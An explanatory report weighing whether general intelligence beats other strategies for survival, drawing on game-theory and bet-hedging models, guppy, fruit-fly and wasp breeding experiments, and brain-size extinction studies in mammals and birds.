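# Does general intelligence outcompete other strategies for survival and economic success?

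## What it would mean for intelligence to dominate

General intelligence is the capacity to solve many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones, by learning and reasoning. Humans have more of it than any other species. They control much of the planet, live on every continent, and number more than eight billion. Some writers conclude that general intelligence beats every other way of surviving or prospering, and that it should keep growing wherever agents compete. Others answer that most living things manage without it. Plants make up most of the world's biomass, and bacteria come second. These writers see general intelligence as one resource-intensive strategy among many, which succeeds in some conditions but not others.

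Klotz (2026) makes the case for both positions in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* before siding with the doubters. The disagreement is partly about facts, but much of it comes from people using "intelligence", "success" and "dominate" in different ways.

### Intelligence, strategy and power

Students of human and animal minds mean roughly the same thing by intelligence. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, found that definitions in both fields stress reasoning and flexible behaviour: an intelligent animal picks up new knowledge from its surroundings and uses it on problems it has not met before. They contrast this with the digging wasp, which measures a hole before placing a larva and its prey inside. If something interrupts the wasp partway, it has to start the whole sequence again. The routine looks clever, but it serves one job. (Whether even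 humans are truly general is itself in dispute.)

A strategy here means any heritable, learned or designed way of getting resources and continuing or multiplying. It doesn't require a conscious plan, so the wasp's routine counts, as do a bacterium's ability to form spores and a firm's habit of selling only one product.

Researchers in AI often define intelligence by its results instead. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to any system, whatever its senses or hardware, and treated intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. This definition is sensible for comparing machines on set tasks, but it is a bad way to ask whether intelligence brings success, because it makes the answer yes by definition. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, recalls offering this definition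 in conversation and being told that it would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Legg and Hutter noted a similar problem with measuring intelligence by survival or number of offspring, which might make bacteria the most intelligent life on Earth.

Testing whether intelligence leads to success requires measuring intelligence separately from success, for example by performance on unfamiliar problems. The comparison also has to hold other advantages fixed, because someone who inherits wealth may achieve more than a more intelligent person born poor. The aim is to measure the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more an agent achieves for each further gain in intelligence when its other resources stay the same.

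Success also needs a careful definition. Klotz objects that people judge species by technology and control of the environment, which general intelligence produces, and then conclude that general intelligence is the key to success. Klotz prefers to measure persistence, the length of time a lineage lasts before extinction. This avoids the circular reasoning but is biased against young species, which cannot score well however good their prospects are.

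### Three senses of "dominate"

A strategy may dominate by displacing its rivals, by controlling most of the resources, or by outlasting the others, and it often does one of these without the rest. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, describes *Homo sapiens* as the most dominant species on Earth for at least several millennia. This is a claim about control, since it would be strange to call a species only about 300,000 years old dominant for its duration. According to Klotz, the teeth of sabre-toothed cats of the genus *Smilodon* made them highly effective hunters of large prey, but became a fatal liability once that prey declined.

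Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on other agents' choices, defines dominance more strictly. A dominant strategy does better than every alternative, whatever the others do. General intelligence would therefore have to beat the alternatives in stable surroundings as well as changeable ones, and among other clever animals as well as simple ones. Burkart and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it does. They argue that where a problem recurs predictably over many generations, natural selection should favour a dedicated, built-in solution, which works quickly and with little effort. General-purpose thinking may need a disproportionate amount of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, and it produces useful behaviour less reliably. They expect it to evolve where social or physical conditions are hard to predict.

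A dominant strategy also does not guarantee prosperity. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defection is the dominant strategy because it does better against either choice. In the population model that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out, defectors therefore increase every generation, until the average payoff has fallen from 3 to 1. Some evolutionary models even preserve strategies that always do worse than an available alternative. Since dominance in the game theorist's sense does not ensure that a strategy prospers or eliminates its rivals, this report uses "dominate" to mean displace, control or outlast, and states which sense applies each time.

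### Growth, plateau or displacement

If general intelligence is an advantage, three things could happen to it over time. It could grow steadily, with each gain making the next possible. It could reach a plateau, where the drawbacks of a further increase equal its benefits. Or something else could displace it, so that intelligent lineages shrink or vanish.

A numerical example shows how intelligence can plateau. Suppose an animal with *x* units of intelligence gains 12√*x* in food and safety, but loses 2*x* through energy use and slower growth. Its net gain is 24 − 8 = 16 at 4 units, 36 − 18 = 18 at 9 units, and 48 − 32 = 16 at 16 units. Selection should carry the population to 9 units and hold it there. A smarter mutant would still solve more problems than its neighbours, but would leave fewer offspring. If the loss were halved to *x*, the best level would rise from 9 to 36. The plateau therefore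 depends on how many resources intelligence requires, so finding one in animals whose brains require a lot does not establish where it would lie for an agent that needs less to think.

The two camps disagree less about whether limits exist than about where they lie. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* takes a strong plateau view, arguing that the need for stable groups keeps natural intelligence fairly low everywhere. If Anyone Builds It's *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page that accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, concedes that intelligence is not one simple quantity, that gains in it may not become gains in power, and that capabilities can hit bottlenecks. But it argues that none of this puts the limit near the human level, since humans have plenty of limitations too and the gap between them and chimpanzees is still enormous.

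A simpler competitor could displace general intelligence by multiplying faster, or conditions could change so that the benefits of thinking no longer outweigh its drawbacks. Klotz adds that general intelligence could eliminate itself, arguing that it is the only biological strategy that creates threats such as nuclear war to the species that has it.

### Specialists and generalists: a worked example

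Whether flexibility is an advantage depends on how the environment varies. A specialist does very well in a narrow range of conditions, while a generalist does fairly well in many. Suppose an organism meets condition A with frequency *p* and condition B otherwise. Specialist A leaves 10 offspring in A and 2 in B, and specialist B does the reverse. A flexible generalist leaves 7 in either condition, after accounting for the energy its brain uses.

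In the first case, conditions vary between individuals, so in every generation some land in A and others in B, as when seeds scatter over dry and damp ground. In a large population, luck averages out and the type with the highest average payoff spreads. Specialist A averages 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 8*p*, which exceeds the generalist's 7 when *p* is above 0.625. By symmetry, specialist B beats the generalist when *p* is below 0.375, and the generalist wins between those two values.

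The result changes if conditions vary between generations, so that everyone alive meets A together or B together. Growth then multiplies from one generation to the next. After one A generation and one B generation, a specialist's line has grown by a factor of 10 × 2 = 20 and the generalist's by 7 × 7 = 49. The growth rate per generation is the geometric mean, the constant rate that would give the same total, which is √20, or about 4.5, for the specialist and 7 for the generalist. The arithmetic mean would overstate the specialist's rate as 6. When A occurs with frequency *p*, specialist A grows by a factor of 10^*p* × 2^(1 − *p*) per generation, which reaches 7 only when *p* is about 0.78. The range in which the generalist wins widens to roughly 0.22 to 0.78.

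With A occurring 70 per cent of the time, the two rules pick different winners:

| Type | Offspring in A | Offspring in B | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Specialist B | 2 | 10 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Generalist | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The reason is that a bad generation leaves fewer parents for every generation after it. Compared with the generalist, specialist A gains a factor of about 1.4 in a good generation and loses a factor of 3.5 in a bad one, so it needs about three and a half good generations to make up for each bad one. When 70 per cent of generations are good, it gets only about 2.3. Over ten generations, seven of them good, one specialist would have 80 million descendants and one generalist about 282 million, if there were room for them all. The specialist's *expected* number is higher, around 643 million, because a minority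 of lucky histories raises the average. The specialist comes out ahead in about 38 per cent of possible histories over ten generations and in about 5 per cent over a hundred.

These two cases are the ends of a scale. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, a review of how organisms cope with unpredictable conditions, give an approximation for a type's long-run growth:

G ≈ μ − ρσ²/2μ

Here μ is the arithmetic mean payoff, σ² is the variance of an individual's payoff, and ρ is the correlation between the payoffs of individuals of the same type. If each individual's luck is independent and the population is large, ρ is close to 0 and only the average matters. If everyone has the same good and bad years, ρ is 1 and the full penalty for variance applies. Real environments can fall anywhere between these extremes. Haaland et al. (2020), in *Generalists versus specialists in fluctuating environments*,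 point out that behavioural ecologists usually compare generalists with specialists on the arithmetic mean alone, which would miss part of the generalist's advantage wherever bad years hit everyone at once.

Intelligence is one way of insuring against an uncertain world, and to dominate it has to give a better payoff than the others, net of the burden of a brain. A thick skin or an undemanding gut could give a generalist the same steady payoff without any thinking. A lineage could also produce a random mix of specialists. Starrfelt and Kokko work through an example with equally common wet and dry years in which a dry-year specialist has an average payoff of 0.79, a wet-year specialist 0.80 and a generalist 0.785. The generalist has the lowest average, but it replaces both specialists, whose geometric means are only 0.762 and 0.775. A fourth type then replaces the generalist. It produces dry-year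 specialists 44 per cent of the time and wet-year specialists otherwise, at random and without forecasting the rain, and its geometric mean is 0.795. In the earlier model, a lineage that split its offspring evenly between the two specialisms would average 6 whatever the weather, so it would lose to a generalist with a payoff of 7. But if A and B were equally common and the burden of a brain brought the generalist's payoff below 6, the mixed lineage would win.

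Fixed payoffs are a simplification, because what a strategy earns can depend on how many others use it. In the standard example, the Hawk–Dove game, Hawks fight over a resource and Doves retreat from a fight. Suppose the resource is worth 4 points and an injury subtracts 10. A lone Hawk among Doves takes the full 4 at every meeting, while Doves who meet each other share and get 2 each. In a population of Hawks, each Hawk averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3 per meeting, so a Dove, who gets 0, does better. The mixture settles at 40 per cent Hawks. Intelligence could likewise become less advantageous as it spreads, if part of its benefit comes from outwitting less intelligent neighbours.

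Sociologists have applied the specialist–generalist model to firms. According to Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, the theory predicts that specialists do better when swings in demand are short, because they can ride out brief hard times. When swings are long, generalists should do better if the swings are also large. John Freeman and Michael Hannan tested this in 1983 on restaurants in 18 Californian cities, counting a short, focused menu as specialism. According to AcaWiki's *Niche width and the dynamics of organizational populations*, the results strongly supported the prediction for long swings but only weakly supported the one for short swings. The outcome also depends on competition. Singh and Lumsden describe markets where many generalists crowd out specialists, but a few large generalists holding the centre leave room for specialists to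 thrive at the edges.

### What the evidence can test

This report uses nine cases because no single body of evidence covers all three of displacement, control and duration. Together, the cases do, on timescales from a few generations to billions of years, and they include each side's favourite examples.

Breeding experiments come closest to a clean test of what animals give up for greater intelligence, because researchers can select for larger brains or faster learning and watch what else changes. Extinction records can help test whether intelligent lineages last longer, but only through relative brain size (brain size compared with what is expected for the animal's body size), which is an imperfect measure of cognitive ability. Bacteria and horseshoe crabs can show whether a lineage needs high intelligence to last, but not whether intelligence would have helped. The rarity of high intelligence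 is evidence of how often evolution favours it, but this evidence is subject to a selection effect, because the question can only be studied on a planet that has produced observers.

Human expansion is the strongest example of displacement and control, but it is hard to separate the effect of individual brainpower from that of cumulative culture, the knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what any one person could invent. Data on pay and political power can be used to measure the returns to intelligence within one species. Those returns also depend on inputs such as capital and trust, and a shortage of any one input limits what the others can produce. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have debated whether one general mind could outdo an economy full of specialists. General-purpose and specialised AI systems can now be compared directly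 because they compete for the same work. For the far future, there are only theoretical models and arguments. The rival there is a replicator that is simpler than an intelligent one and copies itself faster, where a replicator is anything that makes copies of itself and whose traits affect how many further copies are made.

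## Breeding experiments on larger brains and faster learning

Bird species with large brains for their body size tend to survive better in the wild than species with small ones. The brain may not be the cause, because species also differ in diet, habitat and pace of life, and any of these could explain both the brain size and the survival. Selective breeding avoids much of this problem. Researchers take one population, breed some animals for a trait and others against it or at random, and keep them all in the same conditions. The resulting lines share ancestors, so a difference between them comes either from the selection or from chance. If several separate lines all shift the same way, chance is an unlikely explanation.

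Breeding experiments have a weakness too. Genes often affect more than one trait, so breeding for a large brain can also change other traits. In guppies, it made the males' colours brighter.

### Guppies bred for brain size

Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and colleagues set up three breeding stocks of guppies descended from wild fish in a Trinidad river. They split each stock into a line bred for larger brains and a line bred for smaller ones. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues describe the method in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015). Because a living guppy's brain can't be weighed, the team let each pair produce at least two broods, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They compared each brain's weight with the weight expected for a fish of that length, and bred the next generation from the offspring of the pairs with the largest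 or smallest brains for their length.

Brain size responded quickly to selection. After two generations, relative brain size was 9 per cent greater in the large-brained lines than in the small-brained lines, and the gap was 13.8 per cent in a sample of third-generation males. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports a gap of 15.4 per cent by the fifth generation, with a difference of 11.9 per cent in the number of neurons. Adult body size stayed the same. The experiment had no unselected line, so it compared fish bred for large brains only with fish bred for small ones, not with ordinary guppies.

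In the first learning test, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues placed cards with two or four symbols at the sides of a female's tank and put food beside only one of the two numbers (*The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, 2013). After training, they showed the cards without food and noted which way the fish swam first. Large-brained females did better. Males are hard to motivate with food, so Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues gave them a maze with females at the end (*A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search*, 2014). Large-brained males learned the route faster.

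Healy and Rowe (2013), in *Costs and benefits of evolving a larger brain*, doubted that the number test showed better cognition. A fish can learn which card goes with food only if it eats during training, and the small-brained females may have eaten less. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish had no other food and that all of them ate every day, which seems decisive. Healy and Rowe also suggested that a brain that uses more energy might make a fish keener to find food. In a separate trial with 24 females, Kotrschal's team found no reliable difference in how readily the two groups took an unfamiliar pellet.

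Other objections are harder to dismiss. Large-brained fish might have had an unlearned preference for one of the numbers. The team had tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant preference linked to brain size. But finding a significant result in trained fish and a non-significant one in untrained fish is not a direct test of the difference between them. Healy and Rowe also pointed out that a larger optic tectum, the part of the brain that processes vision, might simply make the cards more noticeable. The team replied correctly that the tectum takes up the same share of the brain in both sets of lines, but it is still larger in absolute terms in the large-brained fish.

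The maze result strengthens the case for a real cognitive advantage because it came from the other sex, with a different task and a different reward. The advantage does not extend to everything, though. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that brain size did not predict how 96 females from the seventh generation went about learning when the rewarded choice kept switching.

### What the larger brain takes from the body

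Brain tissue is among the most energy-intensive tissue in a vertebrate's body. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive tissue hypothesis, which holds that a larger brain can evolve only if another organ that uses a lot of energy shrinks to compensate. They were trying to explain how humans can have brains three times the size of a chimpanzee's while using a similar amount of energy at rest per kilogram of body weight. The human gut, which also uses a lot of energy, is much smaller than expected.

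The guppies fit this pattern. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015), in *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, report that after two generations the large-brained lines had smaller guts than the small-brained lines, by 8 per cent in females and 20 per cent in males. The large-brained fish could have made up for their smaller guts by eating more or by extracting more energy from each meal, so the team counted the pellets they ate and compared the energy content of food and faeces. Neither measure differed reliably between the lines, but this is only weak evidence that the fish did not compensate. Large-brained females ate about a quarter more pellets per meal on average, and 12 tanks were too few to tell whether this difference was real or noise.

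Large-brained females grew more slowly than small-brained ones over their first ten weeks, although males did not, and the two groups had reached similar sizes by the age of two. Slow early growth matters because small guppies are more vulnerable and mature later. Kotrschal and colleagues had already reported a more direct disadvantage in the original 2013 paper on these lines, in *Current Biology*. They found that large-brained fish had about 15 per cent fewer offspring.

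Large-brained guppies also age faster. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept fish in individual tanks, with plenty of food and no predators, until they died. Small-brained fish lived for an average of 1,274 days and large-brained fish for 1,044, and all three pairs of lines showed the same trend. The large-brained fish therefore lived about 18 per cent shorter lives. The paper's summary gives this difference as 22 per cent, which is how much longer the small-brained fish lived. The most likely explanation is that energy used by the brain is not available for maintaining the rest of the body. The large-brained lines also have a weaker innate immune response, the body's general first defence against infection.

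Aiello was wary of generalising from these findings, noting in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that species can support large brains through different trade-offs. Aiello wanted to see the experiment repeated in mammals such as mice.

### Adding a predator

A fish has little use for intelligence in a safe tank with unlimited food. To test whether a larger brain helps in more dangerous surroundings, Kotrschal and colleagues built six artificial streams, each with gravel slopes, a current and shallows where guppies could take refuge. They put 800 tagged adults into each stream, half large-brained and half small-brained, with equal numbers of each sex. After giving the guppies six weeks to settle in, they added one pike cichlid to each stream. Pike cichlids are natural predators of guppies that lie in wait and strike at passing fish. The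 researchers counted the survivors every week until week 20.

Large-brained females survived 13.5 per cent longer than small-brained ones. By the end, about 50 per cent of the large-brained females were alive, against 44 per cent of the small-brained females. Males showed no detectable difference, with 38 per cent of the large-brained and 40 per cent of the small-brained still alive. The team suggests that colour explains this. Males in the large-brained lines are more colourful, which attracts both females and predators, and the added predation may have cancelled any benefit of thinking better. No one has tested this directly in these lines. Since breeding for brain size can change other traits too, the survival results can't be attributed to brain tissue alone.

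The experiment did not count offspring in the streams, but a rough calculation suggests that large-brained females' better survival alongside a pike cichlid roughly made up for their smaller families. At week 20 there were about 15 per cent more large-brained than small-brained females for the same starting number. If each produced 15 per cent fewer young, their combined output would be 1.15 × 0.85, or about 98 per cent of the small-brained females' output. If instead the cichlid went on killing at a steady rate, large-brained females could expect about 20 per cent more time to breed, and the figure would be 1.20 × 0.85, or 102 per cent. Without the cichlid, they would still have smaller families but no survival advantage to offset them. The calculation leaves out slower growth and any extra matings that the brighter males obtained.

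The shorter lifespan of large-brained guppies hardly affected the results in the streams, because faster ageing is a serious disadvantage only for guppies that don't get eaten first. The fish in the streams were about a year old when the experiment ended, and roughly half were already dead. Of their parents, which lived in safety, 95 per cent were still alive at that age, with no difference between large-brained and small-brained fish.

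Kotrschal and colleagues conclude that fish with small brains and large families should do well where predators are few and food is abundant, while fish with large brains and smaller families should do well where predators are common and food is scarce or patchy. The part about food is still a prediction, because the researchers fed the fish in the streams generously. A large-brained fish therefore had no chance to benefit from finding food more efficiently, and did not have to take extra risks to feed its brain.

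Predation does not always favour larger brains, even in guppies. In *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* (2022), Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues studied fish that had not been bred for brain size. They let a cichlid hunt groups of 180 guppies until 13 to 23 per cent remained, then compared the survivors' brains with those of guppies that had seen and smelled the predator from behind a barrier. Survivors had relatively larger brains than the controls among large females, but relatively smaller brains among small females. Males again showed no difference. The team also cites work on killifish and sticklebacks that links predators to smaller brains. Small fish may benefit more from growing or hiding than from thinking, but these experiments cannot show whether that is true.

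### Fruit flies and wasps bred for learning

Researchers can bypass the argument over brain size by breeding insects for learning itself. Fruit flies can learn to avoid an odour paired with a mechanical shock, and breeding from the best learners improves this ability substantially. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008) infer that wild flies already carry the genes for better learning, because a few generations of breeding can produce it. Natural selection has not made those genes common, so they reason that something must be preventing better learning from spreading.

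One possible disadvantage of better learning is a weaker ability to compete for food. Frédéric Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred flies for better learning and found that their larvae competed less well when food was very scarce. An animal has this disadvantage whether or not it ever uses its ability to learn. Burger and colleagues found that adult flies from lines bred for learning had lifespans 15 per cent shorter than flies from unselected lines. They also tested flies that had become long-lived through other selection. These learned almost 40 per cent less well when young, though the difference disappeared with age. The flies bred for learning still developed as fast as the controls, survived as often from egg to adult and withstood drying out equally well.

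Selection for coping with hardship can also reduce learning. Flies that adapted to poor food evolved to learn less well, according to *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008). The review *Evolutionary ecology of learning* gives such trade-offs as one possible reason why flies have not already evolved to learn as well as they could.

However, the genetic link between learning and hardiness may be weak. Nepoux, Babin and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster*, crossed twelve inbred lines from a wild Swiss population in every combination. They found no genetic correlation between learning and either survival on poor food or resistance to a bacterial infection. This counts against the idea that better learners are always frailer, but it is weaker evidence against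 a modest trade-off, because with twelve lines a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Experiments on parasitoid wasps more seriously challenge the idea that learning always involves a biological trade-off. Female *Nasonia vitripennis* lay their eggs in fly pupae and can learn to associate a colour with finding them. *What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019) compared four lines bred to learn such an association quickly with four control lines. Ten generations of selection had raised the wasps' score in a two-way choice from the equivalent of about 62 per cent correct to 67 per cent. The study found no significant loss in the selected lines' lifespan, fat reserves, body size, eggs, offspring or memory over five days. Earlier work on the same lines had found no change in brain size.

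The selected wasps could easily have had shorter lives than the controls, despite the finding of "no significant loss" in lifespan. Their estimated death rate was 22 per cent higher, with a margin of error from 12 per cent lower to 69 per cent higher.

In a more sensitive test, the team stopped selecting some lines for fast learning. If fast learning greatly reduced fitness, it should have disappeared quickly. After 22 generations without selection, the wasps still learned better than the controls, but less well than wasps from lines that were still selected every six or seven generations. This slow decline suggests that fast learning reduces fitness only slightly. Liefting and colleagues think the larger disadvantage may come from the time an animal spends learning, its poor performance meanwhile, and the danger of quickly learning something false, rather than from physical demands on its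 body.

The New York Times (2014) reported an experiment by Brian Hollis and Kawecki in which male fruit flies became worse at learning after a few dozen generations of forced monogamy. Males normally fight off rivals and choose among females, so the benefit of learning seems to depend partly on competition for mates, as well as on food and predators. In guppies, by contrast, competition for mates favours the bright colours that may have cancelled the benefit of a larger brain.

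### Slow learners that outlived quick ones

Laboratory animals don't have to find food or avoid predators. Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *The quick are the dead*, gave learning tests to 154 pheasant chicks in Devon and then released them into the wild. This was not a breeding experiment, so it can show only a correlation between learning and survival, but all the birds had grown up in the same conditions.

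Each chick first learned which wells held a mealworm. The cue was position in one year and colour in the next. The researchers then switched the rewarded and unrewarded wells. Psychologists call this second stage reversal learning and often treat it as a measure of flexibility, which is central to most definitions of general intelligence. The 76 birds still alive sixty days after release had been about 30 per cent slower at reversal learning than the 78 that had died.

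In the first stage, by contrast, heavy birds that learned the original association quickly were more likely to survive than heavy birds that learned it slowly, while among light birds the slow learners were more likely to survive. So even within one species and one pair of tests, whether fast learners survived better depended on what they were learning and how much they weighed.

Madden and colleagues suggest that inflexibility may have helped because the site had feeders full of grain. A bird that found one feeder and stuck to it would cover less ground and meet fewer predators. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Quick reversers had been more exploratory as chicks, but exploration did not predict survival, and among the birds that survived the first season, quick reversers did not visit more feeders. The main effect was also weak. It was in the same direction in both years, but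 when each year was analysed separately, it was statistically significant only in the first. Another problem is that the score measured improvement during the test, so a chick that began the reversal with a strong old habit had more room to improve. I think the result is a reason not to assume that flexibility always helps, but it isn't good evidence that flexibility usually harms.

### How far small differences can be extended

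Whether a larger brain is an advantage depends on an animal's sex and surroundings, even within a single species. Larger-brained female guppies survive better when a cichlid is present but have fewer offspring when there is no predator to escape. Larger-brained males get no survival benefit. Better learning can spread under some conditions, but it is a handicap for fly larvae when food is scarce, and may be one for flexible pheasants when food is plentiful at fixed feeders.

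These experiments do not rule out a net advantage from general intelligence, because they did not test for it and no line acquired anything close to it. The guppy lines differ by about a tenth in brain size, whereas humans and chimpanzees differ by a factor of three. The wasps got slightly better at remembering a colour.

A more basic limitation is that the experiments test only small changes in brain size. If guppies are already near a local optimum, a small change in either direction should bring gains and losses that nearly cancel. The experiments cannot show whether a much larger brain would be far more beneficial, even if intermediate sizes are worse than the current one.

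The burden of a larger brain may also depend on diet. One proposal is that richer food lets an animal support a larger brain with a smaller gut, and Kotrschal and colleagues note Aiello's suggestion that a diet with more meat may have made this possible. An animal clever enough to improve its diet could therefore reduce the burden of its brain. The guppies could not do this because the experimenters chose their food.

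## Brain size and extinction in mammals and birds

A line of guppies that leaves fewer young in a laboratory tank could still belong to a species that lasts for millions of years, so testing whether intelligent lineages outlast others requires comparing whole species. Some researchers compare extinct species with surviving ones. Others use the Red List, on which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) grades living species from "least concern" to "critically endangered".

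Nearly all of these studies use relative brain size as a stand-in for intelligence. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* cites a comparison of mammals and birds in which absolute brain size predicted how well animals did on tests of self-control, but relative brain size was not strongly linked to their scores. A study that finds no effect of relative brain size might therefore have missed an effect of intelligence.

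### Why a large brain could help or harm a species

The cognitive buffer hypothesis holds that a large brain protects animals from changes in their surroundings by letting them change their behaviour. For example, a bird might find another kind of food when its usual food runs out. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol, Székely and colleagues, 2007) tested this on adult death rates from 303 wild populations of 224 bird species, and found that species with larger brains for their size had lower death rates. Harvard Gazette's *Big brains better for birds* (2007) reports that, in the study, 6 to 12 per cent of adult cockatoos died each year, compared with about 35 per cent of willow ptarmigan and 50 per cent of spruce grouse, which weigh about the same as some cockatoos but have much smaller brains.

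A species with long-lived adults can still go extinct if it doesn't replace the adults that die. If half of all spruce grouse die each year, each pair has to raise an average of one chick to adulthood every year. If 10 per cent of cockatoos die each year, each pair has to raise an average of only one every five years. If hunters then kill an extra 10 per cent of the adults of each species every year, the grouse need 1.2 new adults per pair per year, a fifth more than before, while the cockatoos need 0.4, twice as many as before.

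Large-brained species usually breed slowly because brains take a long time to grow, so the young spend longer in the womb or with their parents and start breeding later. Large-brained mammals also tend to live at lower densities, perhaps because each animal needs more food. The British Ecological Society's *Survival of the thickest* compares the Barbary macaque with the siamang, a gibbon. Both weigh about 11 kilograms and eat similar food, but the macaque has a 95-gram brain and lives at 36 animals per square kilometre, while the siamang has a 123-gram brain and lives at 14.

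Slow breeding also makes the bird result harder to interpret. A slow-breeding species with a high death rate would soon die out, so the slow breeders still alive must have low death rates. If large brains slow breeding, large-brained species would have low death rates even if their brains did not help them survive. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* (Minias and Podlaszczuk, 2017) partly addresses this problem. It found that, across 384 species, larger-brained birds had longer maximum lifespans even after allowing for clutch size, incubation time and how developed the chicks are at hatching. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* reports that larger-brained parrots live longer, but that longer-lived species are also more likely to be at risk of extinction.

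The largest-brained primates breed so slowly that a population could barely grow even if no animal died early. Song and van Schaik (2025), in *Slowly but Surely*, summarise earlier comparisons of primates in standard deviations, a measure of how widely species differ. A species one standard deviation above average in relative brain size ranks above about five in six others. It starts breeding 0.6 standard deviations later than average and has a birth rate 0.5 standard deviations lower, but its maximum lifespan is only 0.2 standard deviations longer.

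Song and van Schaik suspected that these calculations left out the survival of the young. Using long-term records of 18 wild primate species, they found that females' survival to breeding age was 0.77 standard deviations higher for each extra standard deviation of relative brain size, compared with 0.47 for body size. The pattern was already visible in the first year of life, which suggests that larger-brained parents protect and feed their young better. Slow breeding itself might instead explain the higher survival, because mothers that put less into frequent births live longer and can finish raising the young they have. The study used only unhunted populations in largely undisturbed habitats, so it shows how large-brained primates can sustain themselves in the conditions in which they evolved, but not how they fare under hunting and logging.

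### Red List studies of living mammals

Abelson (2016), in *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals*, found that living species with large brains for their bodies were more likely to be endangered, especially if their bodies were small. The data included museum specimens of more than 1,650 animals from 160 species in the Americas, plus a second set covering more than 600 species worldwide, according to *Big-brained mammals more likely to go extinct, study says* (2016). In Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*, Abelson suggests that an animal whose brain uses a lot of energy may suffer more when food is scarce, and that there may be problems, such as polluted water, that no animal can solve by thinking.

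*Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) objected that Abelson had ignored other traits that go with both brain size and extinction risk. The study used path analysis, which tests whether the data are consistent with diagrams of how traits might influence each other. It compared 36 diagrams using data on 474 species, accounting for similarities between related species. In the diagrams that fit best, larger brains led to longer pregnancies and later weaning, which led to higher extinction risk. None of these diagrams needed a direct link between brain size and risk, so the disadvantage seemed to come entirely from slow breeding.

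Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues conclude that the burdens of a large brain now outweigh its benefits in mammals, but their study measured the burdens much better than the benefits. Any benefit from flexible behaviour would have appeared as a direct link between larger brains and lower extinction risk. Their separate estimate of the direct link between brain size and risk was 0.41, where a positive number means higher risk. The plausible range, from −1.07 to 2.11, includes a substantial benefit. Among the 228 species that people hunt or otherwise exploit, the estimate pointed to lower risk for larger-brained species, though not reliably.

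The Red List's rules also account for part of the link between slow breeding and risk. One of its main criteria is how far a population has fallen over ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. If two species are both shrinking by 2 per cent a year, one with short generations loses 18 per cent in ten years, which is below the 30 per cent needed to count as "vulnerable". One with twenty-year generations loses 70 per cent over sixty years and counts as "endangered". The rule is sensible because slow breeders take longer to recover, but it would give them worse grades even if every species were declining at the same rate. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues checked for a related problem by leaving out 21 species that the IUCN had listed because their populations were small. Their results held, but the check does not address the generation rule.

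Primates were the exception in the path analysis. Larger-brained primates were at greater risk even after allowing for pregnancy, weaning and population density. This may be because the analysis did not include the size of a species' range. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* found that range size and the number of habitats a species uses were the most robust predictors of risk across all the vertebrate classes it studied. A large-brained monkey may be at risk because it lives only in one shrinking forest, rather than because of its brain size.

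Asanbe (2026), in *Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria*, did include range size and still found larger brains in the species at risk. Across 314 species, brain mass was the most consistent predictor of threats including farming, hunting, building and climate change. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the study recorded only whether a species' Red List entry mentioned each threat, however minor, and entries for well-studied animals such as primates may simply be longer. Asanbe also misreads one result, taking a negative link between body mass and risk from farming to mean that larger animals are in more danger.

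### Mammals that have already died out

The Red List predicts extinctions, but fossils record them. Between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, most of the world's largest land mammals disappeared as the climate swung and humans spread. Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, compared 50 of the species that died out with 291 that are still alive. Since brains don't fossilise, they measured the space inside the skull. The survivors had larger brains for their size, but how much larger depended on what the researchers compared:

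| Comparison | How much larger the survivors' brains were |
|---|---|
| All species of similar body size | 83% |
| Allowing for differences between orders, such as carnivores and primates | 53% |
| Allowing for the whole family tree | 14% |

The gap shrinks because the extinct species were concentrated in a few small-brained groups, including giant ground sloths, glyptodonts (armoured relatives of armadillos) and giant relatives of wombats. The first comparison effectively matches a ground sloth with a buffalo and treats the whole difference in brain size as related to survival. But sloths differ from buffalo in many other ways, any of which might have caused their extinction. Sloths also share most of their evolutionary history, so ten extinct sloth species are not ten independent pieces of evidence that small brains raise the risk of extinction. Comparing species with their close relatives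 deals with this problem and leaves the 14 per cent gap.

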